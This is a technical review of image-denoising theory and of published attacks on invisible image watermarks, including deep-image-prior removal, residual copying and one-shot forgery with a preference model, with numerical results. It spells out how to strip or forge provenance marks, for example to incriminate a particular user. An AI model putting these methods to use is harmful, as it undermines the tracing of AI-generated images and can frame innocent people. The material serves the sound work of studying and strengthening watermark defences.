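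### What a denoiser learns

Take a clean picture *x* and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation *σ* to every pixel value, which gives a noisy picture *y*. A denoiser receives *y* and has to guess *x*. Many clean pictures could have produced the same *y*, and the guess with the lowest expected squared error is their average, weighted by how probable each one is. A formula from the statistics of the 1950s and 1960s gives this average:

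$$\mathbb{E}[x\mid y]=y+\sigma^2\,\nabla\log p(y)$$

The left side is the weighted average of the possible clean pictures. On the right, *p*(*y*) is the probability density of noisy pictures, which is high for pictures that look like ordinary ones with noise added. The score, ∇log *p*(*y*), has one number for each pixel value. Together these numbers give the direction in which small changes to *y* raise the log-density fastest, and how steeply it rises. The factor *σ*² makes the correction larger when there is more noise.

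The formula follows because the density of noisy pictures is the density of clean ones blurred by a Gaussian. The logarithm of a Gaussian centred on *x* has slope (*x* − *y*)/*σ*² at *y*. Averaging that slope over the clean pictures that could have produced *y* gives ∇log *p*(*y*) = (E[*x*|*y*] − *y*)/*σ*², which rearranges to the formula.

Suppose a picture is a single number whose clean values follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 40 grey levels, and the noise has a standard deviation of 20. Noisy values then have a variance of 1,600 + 400 = 2,000, and the slope of their log-density at *y* is −*y*/2,000. The formula gives a best guess of *y* − 400*y*/2,000, or 0.8*y*. If clean values had a standard deviation of only 5, the best guess would be about 0.06*y*, because nearly all of the observed value would be noise.

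The formula does not explain why denoisers work on unfamiliar pictures, and if anything makes it more puzzling, because *p* depends on which clean pictures exist. A network that minimised its error perfectly over a finite training set would treat those pictures as the only possible ones. *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026) shows that at low noise such a network would return the training picture closest to its input. Useful denoisers must therefore fall short of a perfect fit, and how they fall short explains why they work on unfamiliar pictures.

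### Separate training sets, nearly the same denoiser

In *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) tested how much a denoiser depends on the particular pictures it was trained on. They removed near-duplicates from the CelebA face collection, drew pairs of non-overlapping subsets, and trained one network on each subset, using 80-by-80-pixel pictures. Both networks then generated a face from the same random noise.

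With 100 training pictures or fewer, each network reproduced faces from its own subset. With 1,000, the networks produced distorted versions of training faces. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces, which did not resemble those in either subset. Photographs of bedrooms gave the same result. For bedrooms of 32 by 32 pixels, a smaller network needed 20,000 pictures in each subset, so the required number depends on the image size and the network.

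This agreement also holds between networks with different architectures and training procedures, according to *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026). A survey, *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), reports that a linear theory explains much of the agreement. The best linear denoiser depends only on the average training picture and on how pixel values vary together, and two large samples from the same source share both.

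The experiment's main limit is that both halves contained faces from the same collection. The result shows that it hardly matters which faces a network learns from, but it doesn't show that a face denoiser would work well on landscapes.

The agreement also weakens when there is little noise. Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, repeated the experiment with 100,000 faces in each half and compared the directions in which the two networks changed the same noisy picture. The directions were very similar at high noise. At the lowest noise, about a quarter of a grey level, their cosine similarity was 0.55, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

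### Ripples along edges and across smooth regions

To find out what the networks had in common, Kadkhodaie and colleagues examined the Jacobian *J*, the matrix that describes how each output pixel responds to a small change in each input pixel. Their networks contain no additive constants, so the output is exactly *J* times the input, although *J* itself varies with the input. They treat *J* as symmetric, which is approximately true, and this lets them write the denoiser as

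$$f(y)=\sum_k \lambda_k\,\langle y,e_k\rangle\,e_k$$

Each *e_k* is a pattern the size of the picture, and the patterns are all at right angles to each other. The product ⟨*y*, *e_k*⟩ measures how strongly pattern *k* is present in the noisy picture. The network multiplies that strength by a factor *λ_k*, usually between 0 and 1, and adds the patterns back together. If the patterns were fixed in advance and pattern *k* had strength *c_k* in the clean picture, the best factor would be

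$$\lambda_k=\frac{c_k^2}{c_k^2+\sigma^2}$$

This is the same shrinkage as in the single-number example. Strong patterns pass almost unchanged, and patterns weaker than the noise mostly disappear.

The patterns a trained network uses depend on the picture. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found ripples that run along the picture's contours and others that fill its smooth regions, and they call these sets of patterns geometry-adaptive harmonic bases. The network keeps the slow ripples and shrinks the fast ones. None of this is specific to faces. Pictures of most subjects consist largely of smooth regions with edges between them, so such a network should work on many subjects.

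Two further experiments suggest that the preference comes from the network's design as well as its data. In one, each training picture showed a single disk on a plain background, and the disk's position, size and brightness varied, as did the background's brightness. Five numbers describe each picture completely, so at low noise an ideal denoiser would keep only five patterns. The network kept those five but also kept some unnecessary ripples, which let extra noise through.

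In the other experiment, Kadkhodaie and colleagues scrambled 100,000 images of faces, rearranging the pixels of each in the same random way. In principle this makes denoising no harder, since an ideal denoiser could undo the rearrangement, clean the face and scramble it again. But neighbouring pixels were no longer related, and the network did much worse than on ordinary faces. The network's advantage depends on nearby pixels being related, as they are in almost every picture that an attacker might want to alter.

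### Rebuilding a picture from borrowed patches

Nguyen and colleagues tested the move to unfamiliar pictures directly. They consider networks in which each output pixel depends only on a small patch around it, and which apply the same rule everywhere in the picture. For a finite training set, they work out the best denoiser that meets these two conditions:

$$\hat{x}(y)[i]=\sum_{x}\sum_{j} w_{ij}(x)\,x[j],\qquad w_{ij}(x)\propto\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|y_i-x_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

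Here *y_i* is the noisy patch around pixel *i*, and *x_j* is the patch around pixel *j* of a training picture *x*. The weights add up to 1, so each output pixel is a weighted average of the centres of training patches, with the most weight on the patches that look most like the noisy one. The training pictures of faces contain no trucks, but a truck's edges and flat panels may well resemble small pieces of hair, cheek and background.

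The team trained a network on 10,000 face images of 32 by 32 pixels and ran it on CIFAR-10, a dataset of animal and vehicle pictures. At high noise, the formula predicted the network's output closely, even though both were based only on faces. It predicted the output less closely at low noise, where few training patches are similar to a patch from an unfamiliar image.

This explains most directly why restoration carries over to new subjects, but it is too coarse to predict what happens to a watermark. In the main tests, the formula and the networks agreed to a PSNR of about 25 decibels or better. At 25 decibels, a typical pixel value differs by 14 grey levels, several times the change most watermarks make. Nguyen and colleagues also modified their networks to use only small patches, while the large diffusion models in removal attacks use much more of the image.

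### Unfamiliar noise

A denoiser may also be given images with noise levels outside its training range. Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019) found in *Robust and Interpretable Blind Image Denoising via Bias-Free Convolutional Neural Networks* that standard networks fail badly on such images. They traced the failure to the additive constants, or biases, in the networks' layers, whose combined effect is small within the training range but grows very rapidly beyond it.

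They removed every additive constant from the network. A bias-free network of this kind, trained on noise of up to 10 grey levels, still worked well at 90. Without additive constants, multiplying all the pixel values by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. Dividing a picture with noise of 90 levels by nine gives a picture with noise of 10 levels and a ninth of the contrast, and the network's outputs for the two differ only in scale. The network therefore handles heavy noise as it would light noise on a faint picture, which is presumably closer to its training photographs, since those include dim and flat areas.

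In *Adaptive Denoising via GainTuning*, Mohan, Vincent and colleagues (2021) report that an ordinary network trained on noise levels up to 55 reached a PSNR of 18.5 decibels on 12 standard test photographs with a noise level of 80. A bias-free network reached 24.9 decibels, the same as a network trained on the full range of noise levels.

Recent restoration models still have trouble with unfamiliar noise. *Learning to Restore More* (2026) tested several models trained at noise levels 15, 25 and 50. On one set of colour photographs, they scored about 27 decibels at level 60 but less than 21 at level 100. The kind of noise also matters. *IDF* (2025) reports that large networks such as SwinIR and Restormer tend to overfit to the noise patterns in their training data, and that smaller networks don't generalise well either. This is a bigger problem for an attacker than trouble with unfamiliar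 subjects would be, because a watermark is itself an unfamiliar disturbance.

### What a denoiser does to a watermark

Let *w* be the residual, so that the marked picture is *x* + *w*. If the residual is small, the denoiser's output is roughly

$$f(x+w)\approx f(x)+Jw,\qquad Jw=\sum_k\lambda_k\,\langle w,e_k\rangle\,e_k$$

The first term is what the network would have returned for the clean picture, and *Jw* is what remains of the watermark. The network shrinks each component of the watermark by the factor for its pattern. Fine grain across a clear sky should mostly vanish, while a slow change in brightness, or a ripple that follows an edge, should survive. This is consistent with the results for VINE, which puts its signal into low frequencies and withstood most regeneration attacks.

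Running a denoiser directly on a marked picture may achieve little, though. The picture is nearly clean, so a denoiser that estimates the noise level itself should shrink the patterns in it only slightly. Suppose the picture's own content contributes 5 grey levels to some pattern. With noise of 2.5 levels, the best shrinkage factor for that pattern is 25/(25 + 6.25) = 0.8, so most of any watermark component there would survive. With noise of 25 levels, the factor is 25/(25 + 625), or about 0.04.

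Measurements on real networks are consistent with this. In Mohan and colleagues' bias-free networks, the effective number of patterns that survived fell roughly in inverse proportion to the noise level. Pavlova and Wei found that their denoiser barely improved a picture with noise of about 13 levels, and that with even less noise, the output moved away from the clean picture. Most watermarks are fainter than 13 levels.

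This is why attackers add noise first. The same approximation then applies around the noisy picture *x* + *n*, where the factors are much smaller:

$$f(x+n+w)\approx f(x+n)+Jw$$

The added noise also obscures the watermark by itself, and Zhao and colleagues' removal guarantee is based on this effect. The noise probably makes the overall disturbance look more like the Gaussian noise the network was trained on, since the watermark becomes a small part of that disturbance.

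The same factors apply to the picture's own content. A denoiser has no general way to distinguish a faint watermark from faint texture of the same shape, so removing the watermark also weakens the texture.

This reasoning about watermarks is an inference from a theory of random noise, but a watermark isn't random. It may be the same in every picture or depend closely on the picture's content, and its encoder was usually trained to make marks that survive compression and blurring. That training may push the mark into patterns that denoisers preserve. The approximation also assumes that the mark is too weak to change *J* much, which is doubtful for a strong mark such as StegaStamp's.

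Even if the approximation is accurate, a decoder may still read every bit of a watermark that has lost four-fifths of its strength. A direct test would compute *Jw* for known watermarks and check how well the decoder reads what is left. The denoising studies did not do this because they were not about watermarks.

### The deep image prior attack

If a network's design supplies much of its preference for natural-looking pictures, even an untrained network should be able to remove some watermarks. Liang, Li and Sun (2025), in *A Baseline Method for Removing Invisible Image Watermarks using Deep Image Prior*, tested this extreme case. Their attack uses no training collection, only the one marked picture:

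1. The attacker sets up a convolutional network with random weights and gives it a fixed random input.
2. The attacker adjusts the weights step by step so that the output comes closer to the marked picture.
3. The attacker saves the intermediate outputs and submits them to the detector.
4. Among the outputs in which the detector finds no mark, the attacker keeps the one closest to the marked picture.

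The network would reproduce both the picture and its watermark if given enough steps, but it learns broad shapes and gradual changes much faster than fine detail. If the watermark consists mainly of fine detail, the picture may look nearly complete before the watermark becomes readable.

Liang and colleagues ran the attack on MS-COCO photographs with six post-hoc watermarks. For each watermark, the table compares the attack with the trained model that did best. It shows the best average quality at which each got at least 90% of pictures past a detector that required a bit accuracy above 0.75.

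| Watermark | Untrained network: PSNR, SSIM | Best trained model: PSNR, SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| DwtDctSvd | 35.9 dB, 0.96 | 33.5 dB, 0.90 (VAE) |
| RivaGAN | 34.0 dB, 0.94 | 33.3 dB, 0.90 (VAE) |
| SSL | 31.5 dB, 0.90 | 32.8 dB, 0.90 (VAE) |
| TrustMark | 15.9 dB, 0.56 | 29.1 dB, 0.80 (diffusion purification) |
| StegaStamp | 14.0 dB, 0.47 | 23.8 dB, 0.66 (diffusion purification) |
| RoSteALS | 12.1 dB, 0.42 | 24.9 dB, 0.69 (diffusion purification) |

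The untrained network matched or beat the trained models on DwtDctSvd and RivaGAN and came close on SSL. On the other three watermarks, it evaded the detector only by ruining the image. RoSteALS and StegaStamp put much of their signal into low and middle frequencies, which the network reproduces early. The failure on TrustMark was surprising because its residual is almost invisible, but Liang and colleagues suspect that the residual also lies mainly in low frequencies.

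Results on Tree-Ring depended heavily on the detector's threshold. When the detector caught 95% of watermarked images before the attack, the best images that evaded it had a PSNR of 34.1 decibels relative to the watermarked originals. This fell to 26.1 decibels at a threshold that caught 99%, and to 17.7 at one that caught practically all of them.

The lower half of the table also suggests that training on many pictures lets a model replace broader structures plausibly, while an untrained network can only leave out what it has not yet fitted. The comparison is imperfect because diffusion purification also adds noise, and the untrained network's attack does not.

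Liang and colleagues report that their attack takes up to about 1,000 optimisation steps per picture, but they do not give a running time. The attacker must repeat the optimisation for every picture, whereas a trained remover such as MarkCleaner processes one in a fraction of a second. They call the attack black-box because it requires no knowledge of the watermark, but it also needs a detector to show which outputs are free of the mark. In their tests, they considered one output in every ten over 500 steps, or about 50 candidates per picture. An attacker could make fewer queries by submitting only the candidates that look good. A no-box attacker, who has no access to a detector, would have to guess when to stop, and stopping late brings the watermark back.

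### When the training pictures are too different

Restoration does get worse when the training pictures lack something that the new ones contain. In the GainTuning paper, Mohan and colleagues trained a denoiser on synthetic pictures made of flat, evenly coloured shapes, then used it on photographs with noise of 30 levels. It reached 27.3 decibels, against 29.5 for the same kind of network trained on photographs. It had learned to average over large areas, so it smoothed away fine texture. An attacker's network trained this way might remove the watermark very well but also remove detail from the picture.

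The loss of 2.2 decibels is modest for such crude training pictures. In the same paper, an ordinary network lost 6.4 decibels when the noise was much stronger than any it was trained on. The two kinds of mismatch can't be measured on a common scale, but the comparison suggests that unfamiliar pictures are not necessarily a larger problem than unfamiliar noise levels.

The training pictures do not have to be photographs. In *VibrantLeaves*, Achddou, Gousseau and colleagues (2025) trained denoisers on generated pictures of overlapping abstract shapes with varied outlines, textures and lens blur. These denoisers came within 0.72 decibels, on average, of denoisers trained on photographs. The pictures show no recognisable objects, although their colours come from real photographs. Realistic textures and edges seem to matter much more than realistic subjects for training a denoiser.

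GainTuning adapts a denoiser to a single noisy picture by adjusting one multiplier for each channel of the network, about 0.1% of the parameters. It needs no clean example. It raised the PSNR of the network trained on flat shapes from 27.3 to 28.6 decibels. On scanned documents, it raised the PSNR of a network trained on photographs from 30.0 to 30.7. A network trained only on the noisy document did better still, so photographs are not ideal training data for text. PSNR is also a poor measure of legibility, since a few wrong pixels can turn one letter into another.

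Networks can fail in a more serious way on scientific images. Mohan and colleagues trained a network on simulated electron-microscope pictures of a platinum nanoparticle and applied it to real ones. The output looked clean, but the pattern of atoms in the supporting material was wrong. GainTuning recovered the correct pattern. The same failure might occur with medical scans. Nguyen and colleagues' theory held for MRI scans of knees, but their network had been trained on knee scans, so the test doesn't show whether the theory would hold for a network trained on photographs.

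Studies of image reconstruction differ on how much mismatched training images matter. "Plug-and-play" methods alternate between fitting an image to a blurred or incomplete measurement and denoising the result. *Prior Mismatch and Adaptation in PnP-ADMM with a Nonconvex Convergence Analysis* (2023) found that one such method was fairly robust to a denoiser trained on the wrong kind of image, and that a few examples of the right kind greatly reduced the remaining performance gap.

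Xu, Li and Tang (2026), in *Domain Adaptation of Mismatched Proximal Denoiser for Plug-and-Play Image Reconstruction*, report much larger effects. In severe cases, their method of adapting the denoiser beat ordinary fine-tuning by more than 10 decibels. They also prove a bound on how far the program stays from a stationary point, where small changes to the picture hardly affect its combined score for fitting the measurement and looking like the right kind of image. One term in the bound is proportional to the average squared difference between the denoiser's output and an ideal denoiser's, and more repetitions do not necessarily remove it. Regeneration with a diffusion model also runs a denoiser many times, so its errors on unfamiliar pictures might persist in a similar way.

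An attacker could try to adapt a restoration model to the target generator's pictures, as these studies do for other kinds of image. But if the provider marks everything it releases, all the available examples carry the watermark. A model adapted to them may learn to preserve the mark as part of the picture, much as WMCopier's diffusion model learned to add it.

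## Copying a watermark from one image to another

WMCopier needs thousands of pictures marked with the same message to forge a watermark, but a simpler method can work with just one. The attacker estimates what a marked picture looked like before the encoder changed it, subtracts the estimate from the marked picture, and adds the difference to a new picture. If the decoder finds the provider's message in the new picture, that picture passes as the provider's.

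Write the marked picture as *x* + *w*, where *w* is the residual, and let *x̂* be the attacker's estimate of the clean picture *x*. If *y* is the new picture, the copied residual *ŵ* and the forgery *y_f* are

$$\hat{w}=(x+w)-\hat{x}=w+(x-\hat{x}),\qquad y_f=y+\hat{w}$$

With a perfect estimate, the last bracket would be zero and the attacker would have the exact watermark. In practice, the estimate lacks some of the source picture's texture, which then shows up faintly in the forgery. The estimate also still contains some of the watermark, so the copied watermark is incomplete. *Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!* (2026) reports that one residual is enough to forge a watermark but often leaves visible artefacts, and that averaging residuals from the same user's pictures cancels most of the leftover texture.

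Every removal attack produces an estimate of the clean image, so it can also be used for forgery: the attacker subtracts the estimate from the watermarked image and adds the residual to another image. Even a perfect residual may fail, because the encoder made it for a different image, and whether the decoder can still read it depends on the watermark rather than the attacker's skill.

### The copy attack of 2000

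The idea predates neural watermarks. Kutter, Voloshynovskyy and Herrigel proposed it in *Watermark copy attack* (2000), when most attacks tried to destroy watermarks. The attacker used a filter to estimate the watermark in one image, adapted the estimate to a second image, and added it there. The attack required neither the secret key nor knowledge of the watermarking method, and it was very effective against commercial and non-commercial systems.

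An attacker can hide the copied mark by making it stronger in textured areas, where viewers hardly notice it, and weaker in flat ones. This works best when the attacker and the encoder use the same model of what viewers notice, according to *Attacks on Digital Watermarks* (Voloshynovskiy, Pereira and colleagues, 2001). In a separate article that year, Voloshynovskiy and colleagues included the copy attack in a benchmark that gave a watermark a point if the copied mark was unreadable in the new picture.

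Some hand-designed watermarks resist copying because of how they store bits. Suppose an encoder rounds a pixel value to an even multiple of 10 to store a 0 and to an odd multiple to store a 1. To store a 0 in a pixel of value 43, it rounds down to 40, so the residual is −3. An attacker who copies this residual to a pixel of value 54 gets 51, which is nearest to 50, an odd multiple, so the decoder reads a 1. *Attacks on Digital Watermarks* states more generally that under such a scheme, even a perfectly estimated residual is very unlikely to be valid in another picture. The copy attack mainly threatens watermarks that add a signal largely regardless of the picture's content.

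The article also describes which marks are hardest to estimate in an idealised case where the picture and the mark are both random Gaussian signals. At each frequency, the best filter recovers a fraction of the mark's power equal to the mark's share of the total power. It recovers half where the two are equally strong, and about 1% where the picture has 100 times the mark's power. For a given total strength, the hardest mark to estimate is therefore one that spreads its power over the frequencies in the same proportions as the picture does. Natural pictures have most of their power at low frequencies, so a mark made of fine detail is much easier to copy than one made of broad variations.

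### A network that prefers clean photographs

*Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) replaces the filter with a trained network. Later papers call the attack WMForger. The attacker has one marked picture but no encoder, decoder or pairs of clean and marked pictures. The attacker also has no detector to query, so this is a no-box attack, despite the "black-box" in the title.

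The network is a preference model, which gives each picture a score *R* that should be higher for cleaner pictures. Its training data are photographs from SA-1B, a large public collection, each paired with a copy that carries an artificial pattern. The team generated three kinds of pattern by choosing which frequencies to include:

- Waves combine up to 50 randomly chosen frequencies into overlapping ripples.
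- Noise contains every frequency at a random strength.
- Line patterns contain only a few rows and columns of the frequency spectrum.

The patterns are faint, with a maximum strength of 0.05, or about 13 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. In half of the pairs, the team also concentrated the pattern in detailed areas, where viewers are least likely to notice it. The team made all the patterns without a watermark encoder.

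Let *x*⁺ be the photograph and *x*⁻ the copy with the pattern. Training minimises a ranking loss:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(R(x^{+})-R(x^{-})\big)\big],\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The function *σ* turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that the photograph is the cleaner image. If the photograph scores 3 points higher, the probability is 95%. The loss depends only on this difference, so the scores don't need to show whether a picture is clean in absolute terms. A sharp photograph of gravel may contain more fine grain than a marked photograph of the sky, and no single threshold would then classify both correctly.

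Souček and colleagues tested this by training the same network as an ordinary classifier of clean and altered images. The bit accuracy of its forgeries was close to chance on three of the four watermarks and only 0.60 on the fourth. The pairs also avoid the mismatch that misled the classifiers in *WAVES*, because both images in a pair show the same scene and differ only in the pattern.

The model also had to be trained on adversarial examples. The attack uses the model's gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to raise the score, and a network can rank pictures well while having a useless gradient. When the team followed the gradient of a model trained only on the pairs above, the changes left the watermark in place and added checkerboard patterns. During training, the team therefore took a copy with a pattern, altered it slightly in the direction that raised its score, and trained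 the model to score the original photograph higher than this version too. Without this step, bit accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.65 on the watermark MBRS and from 0.83 to 0.49 on Video Seal.

To attack a marked picture *x_w*, the attacker looks for the change *δ* whose removal raises the score most:

$$\hat{w}=\arg\max_{\delta}\ R(x_w-\delta)$$

The attacker takes a fixed number of small gradient steps, usually 500, and treats the total change as the watermark, *ŵ*. Fixing the number of steps limits how much the picture changes, since nothing else in the formula keeps it close to the original. Fifty steps took six seconds on an older graphics processor. The attacker keeps the cleaned picture to remove a watermark, or adds *ŵ* to a new picture to forge one.

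### What one marked picture is enough for

The team marked 100 SA-1B photographs with each of four post-hoc watermarks, then copied each mark onto another photograph. All photographs marked with a given method carried the same message because averaging and Warfare require it. The table shows the bit accuracy of the forgeries and their PSNR relative to the unmarked photographs.

| Attack | Marked pictures used | CIN | MBRS | TrustMark | Video Seal | PSNR |
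|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 100 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 26.2 dB |
| Warfare | 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 39.6 dB |
| Residual from diffusion purification | 1 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 26.6 dB |
| Preference model | 1 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 31.3 dB |

The preference model matched or beat the other attacks on every watermark except MBRS, where averaging 100 pictures worked better. Purification did nearly as well, which confirms that a removal tool can also forge watermarks, though its forgeries contained more unwanted detail. Warfare changed pictures least, but training its network for each watermark took six days on eight graphics processors. The preference model was trained once for all four watermarks, which took 60 hours on similar hardware.

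Copying from a single picture also gets around the precaution of varying the message between pictures, which made both averaging and WMCopier less effective. The attacker gets whichever message the picture carries, and that message may identify the particular user they want to incriminate.

The forgeries typically differ from the new photographs by about 7 grey levels, which corresponds to a PSNR of 31.3 decibels. Using fewer steps changes the photograph less but makes the copied watermark less accurate. After 50 steps, the PSNR was 39.3 decibels, and bit accuracy was still 0.99 for CIN and 0.75 for MBRS and Video Seal.

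These experiments trained and tested the preference model on photographs from the same collection, so only the watermarks were unfamiliar to it. In *Residual Transferability in Neural Image Watermarking* (Dong, Li and Wang, 2026), the attack also worked on three other photograph collections. That paper used a detector that allowed at most one false alarm in a million and added a classifier trained to catch forgeries, but between 87% and 96% of the MBRS forgeries still got through. Neither paper tested the preference model on AI-generated pictures.

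### The same bit accuracy can mean different things

Comparing the columns of the table is risky because the messages differ in length. Souček and colleagues used 32 bits for CIN and 256 for MBRS, and they point out that 90% accuracy on the shorter message preserves less information than 70% on the longer one. An unmarked picture has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching at least 29 of 32 random bits, but less than a one-in-a-billion chance of matching at least 179 of 256.

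The removal results show how misleading a direct comparison can be. Here a bit accuracy near 0.5 is best for the attacker.

| Attack | CIN | MBRS | TrustMark | Video Seal | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, 100 pictures | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 26.3 dB |
| Diffusion purification with FLUX | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 25.4 dB |
| CtrlRegen, mild setting | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 24.4 dB |
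| Preference model | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 31.2 dB |

The preference model leaves the MBRS mark with a lower bit accuracy than the CIN mark (0.64 against 0.82), but at those averages a detector could still find the MBRS mark and would miss the CIN mark. This holds if both detectors use a two-sided test that allows one false alarm in 10,000 under the coin-toss assumption. The 32-bit CIN detector then needs 28 matches and gets about 26, while the 256-bit MBRS detector needs 160 and gets about 164. Individual pictures vary around these averages.

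The same threshold makes the MBRS forgery result look stronger, because a bit accuracy of 0.83 means about 212 matching bits, far more than detection requires. TrustMark's bit accuracy of 0.61 would on average be too low for detection with any message of up to 256 bits. Getting the detector to recover a specific user's identifier may require a higher bit accuracy than getting it to report a watermark, depending on how many wrong bits the error-correcting code can repair.

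The preference model's advantage in removal is image quality. Its PSNR was about 6 decibels higher than that of the two diffusion attacks, and it added no new detail, although it sometimes blurred water, grass, trees and clouds. After only 50 steps, all four marks were still largely readable in the source pictures, with a bit accuracy of at least 0.83, but the copied residuals already worked as forgeries for three of them, with a bit accuracy of at least 0.75. A forger can succeed with part of the watermark because providers train decoders to read weakened marks. That training also makes removal harder, because the attacker has to remove nearly all of the watermark.

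### Artificial patterns worked better than real watermarks

Training the preference model on real watermarks did not improve forgery on any of the four watermarks tested. Souček and colleagues trained a model on the outputs of the same four encoders that they then attacked. Its forged bit accuracy was 0.67 on MBRS, compared with 0.83 for the model trained on artificial patterns. It was 0.77 instead of 0.83 on Video Seal, and 0.58 instead of 0.61 on TrustMark. Both models reached 1.00 on CIN.

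They attribute this to overfitting, because the real watermarks were less varied than the artificial patterns. Four encoders produce four families of residuals, which a network can learn to recognise without learning what clean images look like in general. Its gradient then gives poor directions once the attack has changed the image slightly and the remaining watermark no longer looks like the training examples.

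The comparison isn't quite fair, because both models ran for the same number of steps and the one trained on real watermarks changed the images less. Its forgeries had a PSNR of 36.9 decibels. The model trained on artificial patterns reached 37.4 decibels when stopped after 100 steps, with a bit accuracy of 0.79 on MBRS, 0.80 on Video Seal and 0.57 on TrustMark. At similar image quality, it was much better than the model trained on real watermarks on MBRS, slightly better on Video Seal and no better on TrustMark.

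The kind of artificial pattern used in training also mattered. In removal tests, a model trained only on noise or only on lines left nearly every bit readable. A model trained only on waves worked about as well as the full mixture on TrustMark and Video Seal, whose residuals look like waves and soft blobs. It did much worse on CIN and MBRS, whose residuals look like dots and a fine grid. So the attacker does not need examples of the provider's watermark, but the artificial patterns must include the general kind of disturbance it makes, and a private watermark with an unusual appearance might resist the attack.

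### Measuring whether a residual carries over

A failed forgery may mean that the attacker estimated the residual badly or that the decoder could not read it in the new picture. To separate the two, Dong and colleagues skip the estimate and use the true residual. Their measure, residual transferability (RT), takes *s* clean pictures, marks them all with the same message, and averages the residuals. It then adds this average to unrelated pictures and records the decoder's mean bit accuracy, *ā_s*:

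$$\mathrm{RT@}s=\max(2\bar{a}_s-1,\ 0)$$

The score is 0 when the decoder does no better than chance and 1 when it reads every bit. The main tests used 100 source pictures, 100 new pictures and five messages.

| Watermark | RT@100 | Equivalent bit accuracy in an unrelated picture |
|---|---|---|
| CIN | 1.00 | 100% |
| VINE | 0.99 | 99% or more |
| MBRS | 0.98 | 99% |
| HiDDeN | 0.28 | 64% |
| RivaGAN | 0.08 | 54% |

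VINE resisted most regeneration attacks, yet its residual is among the easiest to reuse. However, the score doesn't measure how easily an attacker could obtain that residual. VINE's signal lies in low frequencies, so the theory from 2001 suggests it should be hard to estimate. Only 14% to 26% of the preference model's VINE forgeries passed with the additional classifier, but some of the others may have failed because of the classifier and not because of poor estimates.

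The five watermarks differ in design, and also in their training images, message lengths, loss functions and distortions. Dong and colleagues retrained HiDDeN and MBRS while changing these training choices one at a time, with three random seeds for each setting. The scores changed somewhat, but HiDDeN's stayed low and MBRS's stayed high in every setting. This held when the training images changed, so an attacker has little to gain from knowing which images the provider used. The choice of method also mattered much more than the choice of images in the surrogate attacks on HiDDeN and MBRS.

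### Two designs that tie a mark to its picture

The explanation had to lie in the architecture, where Dong's team found two relevant features. HiDDeN's encoder copies the whole message to every position in the picture and mixes it with the local features there. Its decoder keeps a map of features across the picture until a late stage, when it averages the map into a single set of numbers. RivaGAN's encoder has an attention mechanism, which chooses where and how strongly to embed the message based on the picture's content.

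The team removed each feature from the watermark that had it, and added HiDDeN's to other watermarks. They retrained every version without simulated distortions to simplify the comparison. The table shows transferability measured with ten source images.

| Watermark | Change | RT@10 before and after | PSNR of marked pictures before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiDDeN | Message copying and late averaging removed | 0.26 → 0.98 | 28.2 → 41.5 dB |
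| MBRS | Message copying and late averaging added | 0.99 → 0.12 | 42.3 → 27.1 dB |
| CIN | Message copying and late averaging added | 1.00 → 0.10 | 41.6 → 21.7 dB |
| RivaGAN | Adaptive attention replaced by a fixed pattern | 0.07 → 0.95 | 42.1 → 42.1 dB |

Removing both message copying and averaging from HiDDeN raised RT@100 from 0.21 to 0.99. Removing only message copying raised it to 0.23, and removing only averaging raised it to 0.31. It isn't obvious why, since a network with both components could in principle still learn to cover every picture with the same repeated texture, which would carry over perfectly.

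The changes to HiDDeN, MBRS and CIN also altered image quality drastically, and every version with low transferability had a conspicuous watermark. These experiments therefore can't fully separate the effect of the design from that of a much stronger residual. The RivaGAN experiment separates these effects better, because removing the adaptive attention made the watermark transferable while barely changing image quality or ordinary bit accuracy. An attempt to add the HiDDeN design to VINE failed because the network did not learn to decode its own watermarks.

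### When the attacker has an original and its marked version

When a watermark's residual carries over between images, anyone with a clean picture and its marked version can also easily remove the watermark from other pictures. They subtract the pair's residual from marked pictures whose originals they have never seen. This known-original attack is the paired form of averaging, but a single pair can be enough. Someone who can upload their own photographs to a watermarking service can make such pairs.

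In *ResGuard*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained five watermarks on one photograph collection and attacked 5,000 pictures from another. The attacker had a single known pair.

| Watermark | Bit accuracy, same message in both pictures | Bit accuracy, different messages |
|---|---|---|
| HiDDeN | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| MBRS | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| CIN | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| RoSteALS | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| InvisMark | 0.63 | 0.77 |

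The attack caused no visible damage. All five watermarks had survived random noise almost perfectly. An MBRS network also trained to withstand compression and blurring did no better against the attack, with a bit accuracy of 0.57. Ordinary robustness training evidently does not protect a watermark when an attacker subtracts a similar one.

For different messages, the measured bit accuracy averaged 0.74, close to the 0.75 that a simple model predicts. Suppose that each bit has its own additive pattern and that the pattern for a 1 is the opposite of the pattern for a 0. Two random messages agree on about half their bits. Subtraction cancels the pattern for those bits, so the decoder's output is random and is right half the time. For the remaining bits, subtraction makes the pattern stronger and the decoder is always right. The expected bit accuracy is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. An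 accuracy of 0.74 would be low enough to evade a 30-bit detector but not a 256-bit one.

As with other averaging attacks, using more pairs helps only if they all carry the message to be removed. When they did, bit accuracy fell further at first as pairs were added, then levelled off. The attack became weaker with more pairs when each pair carried a different message.

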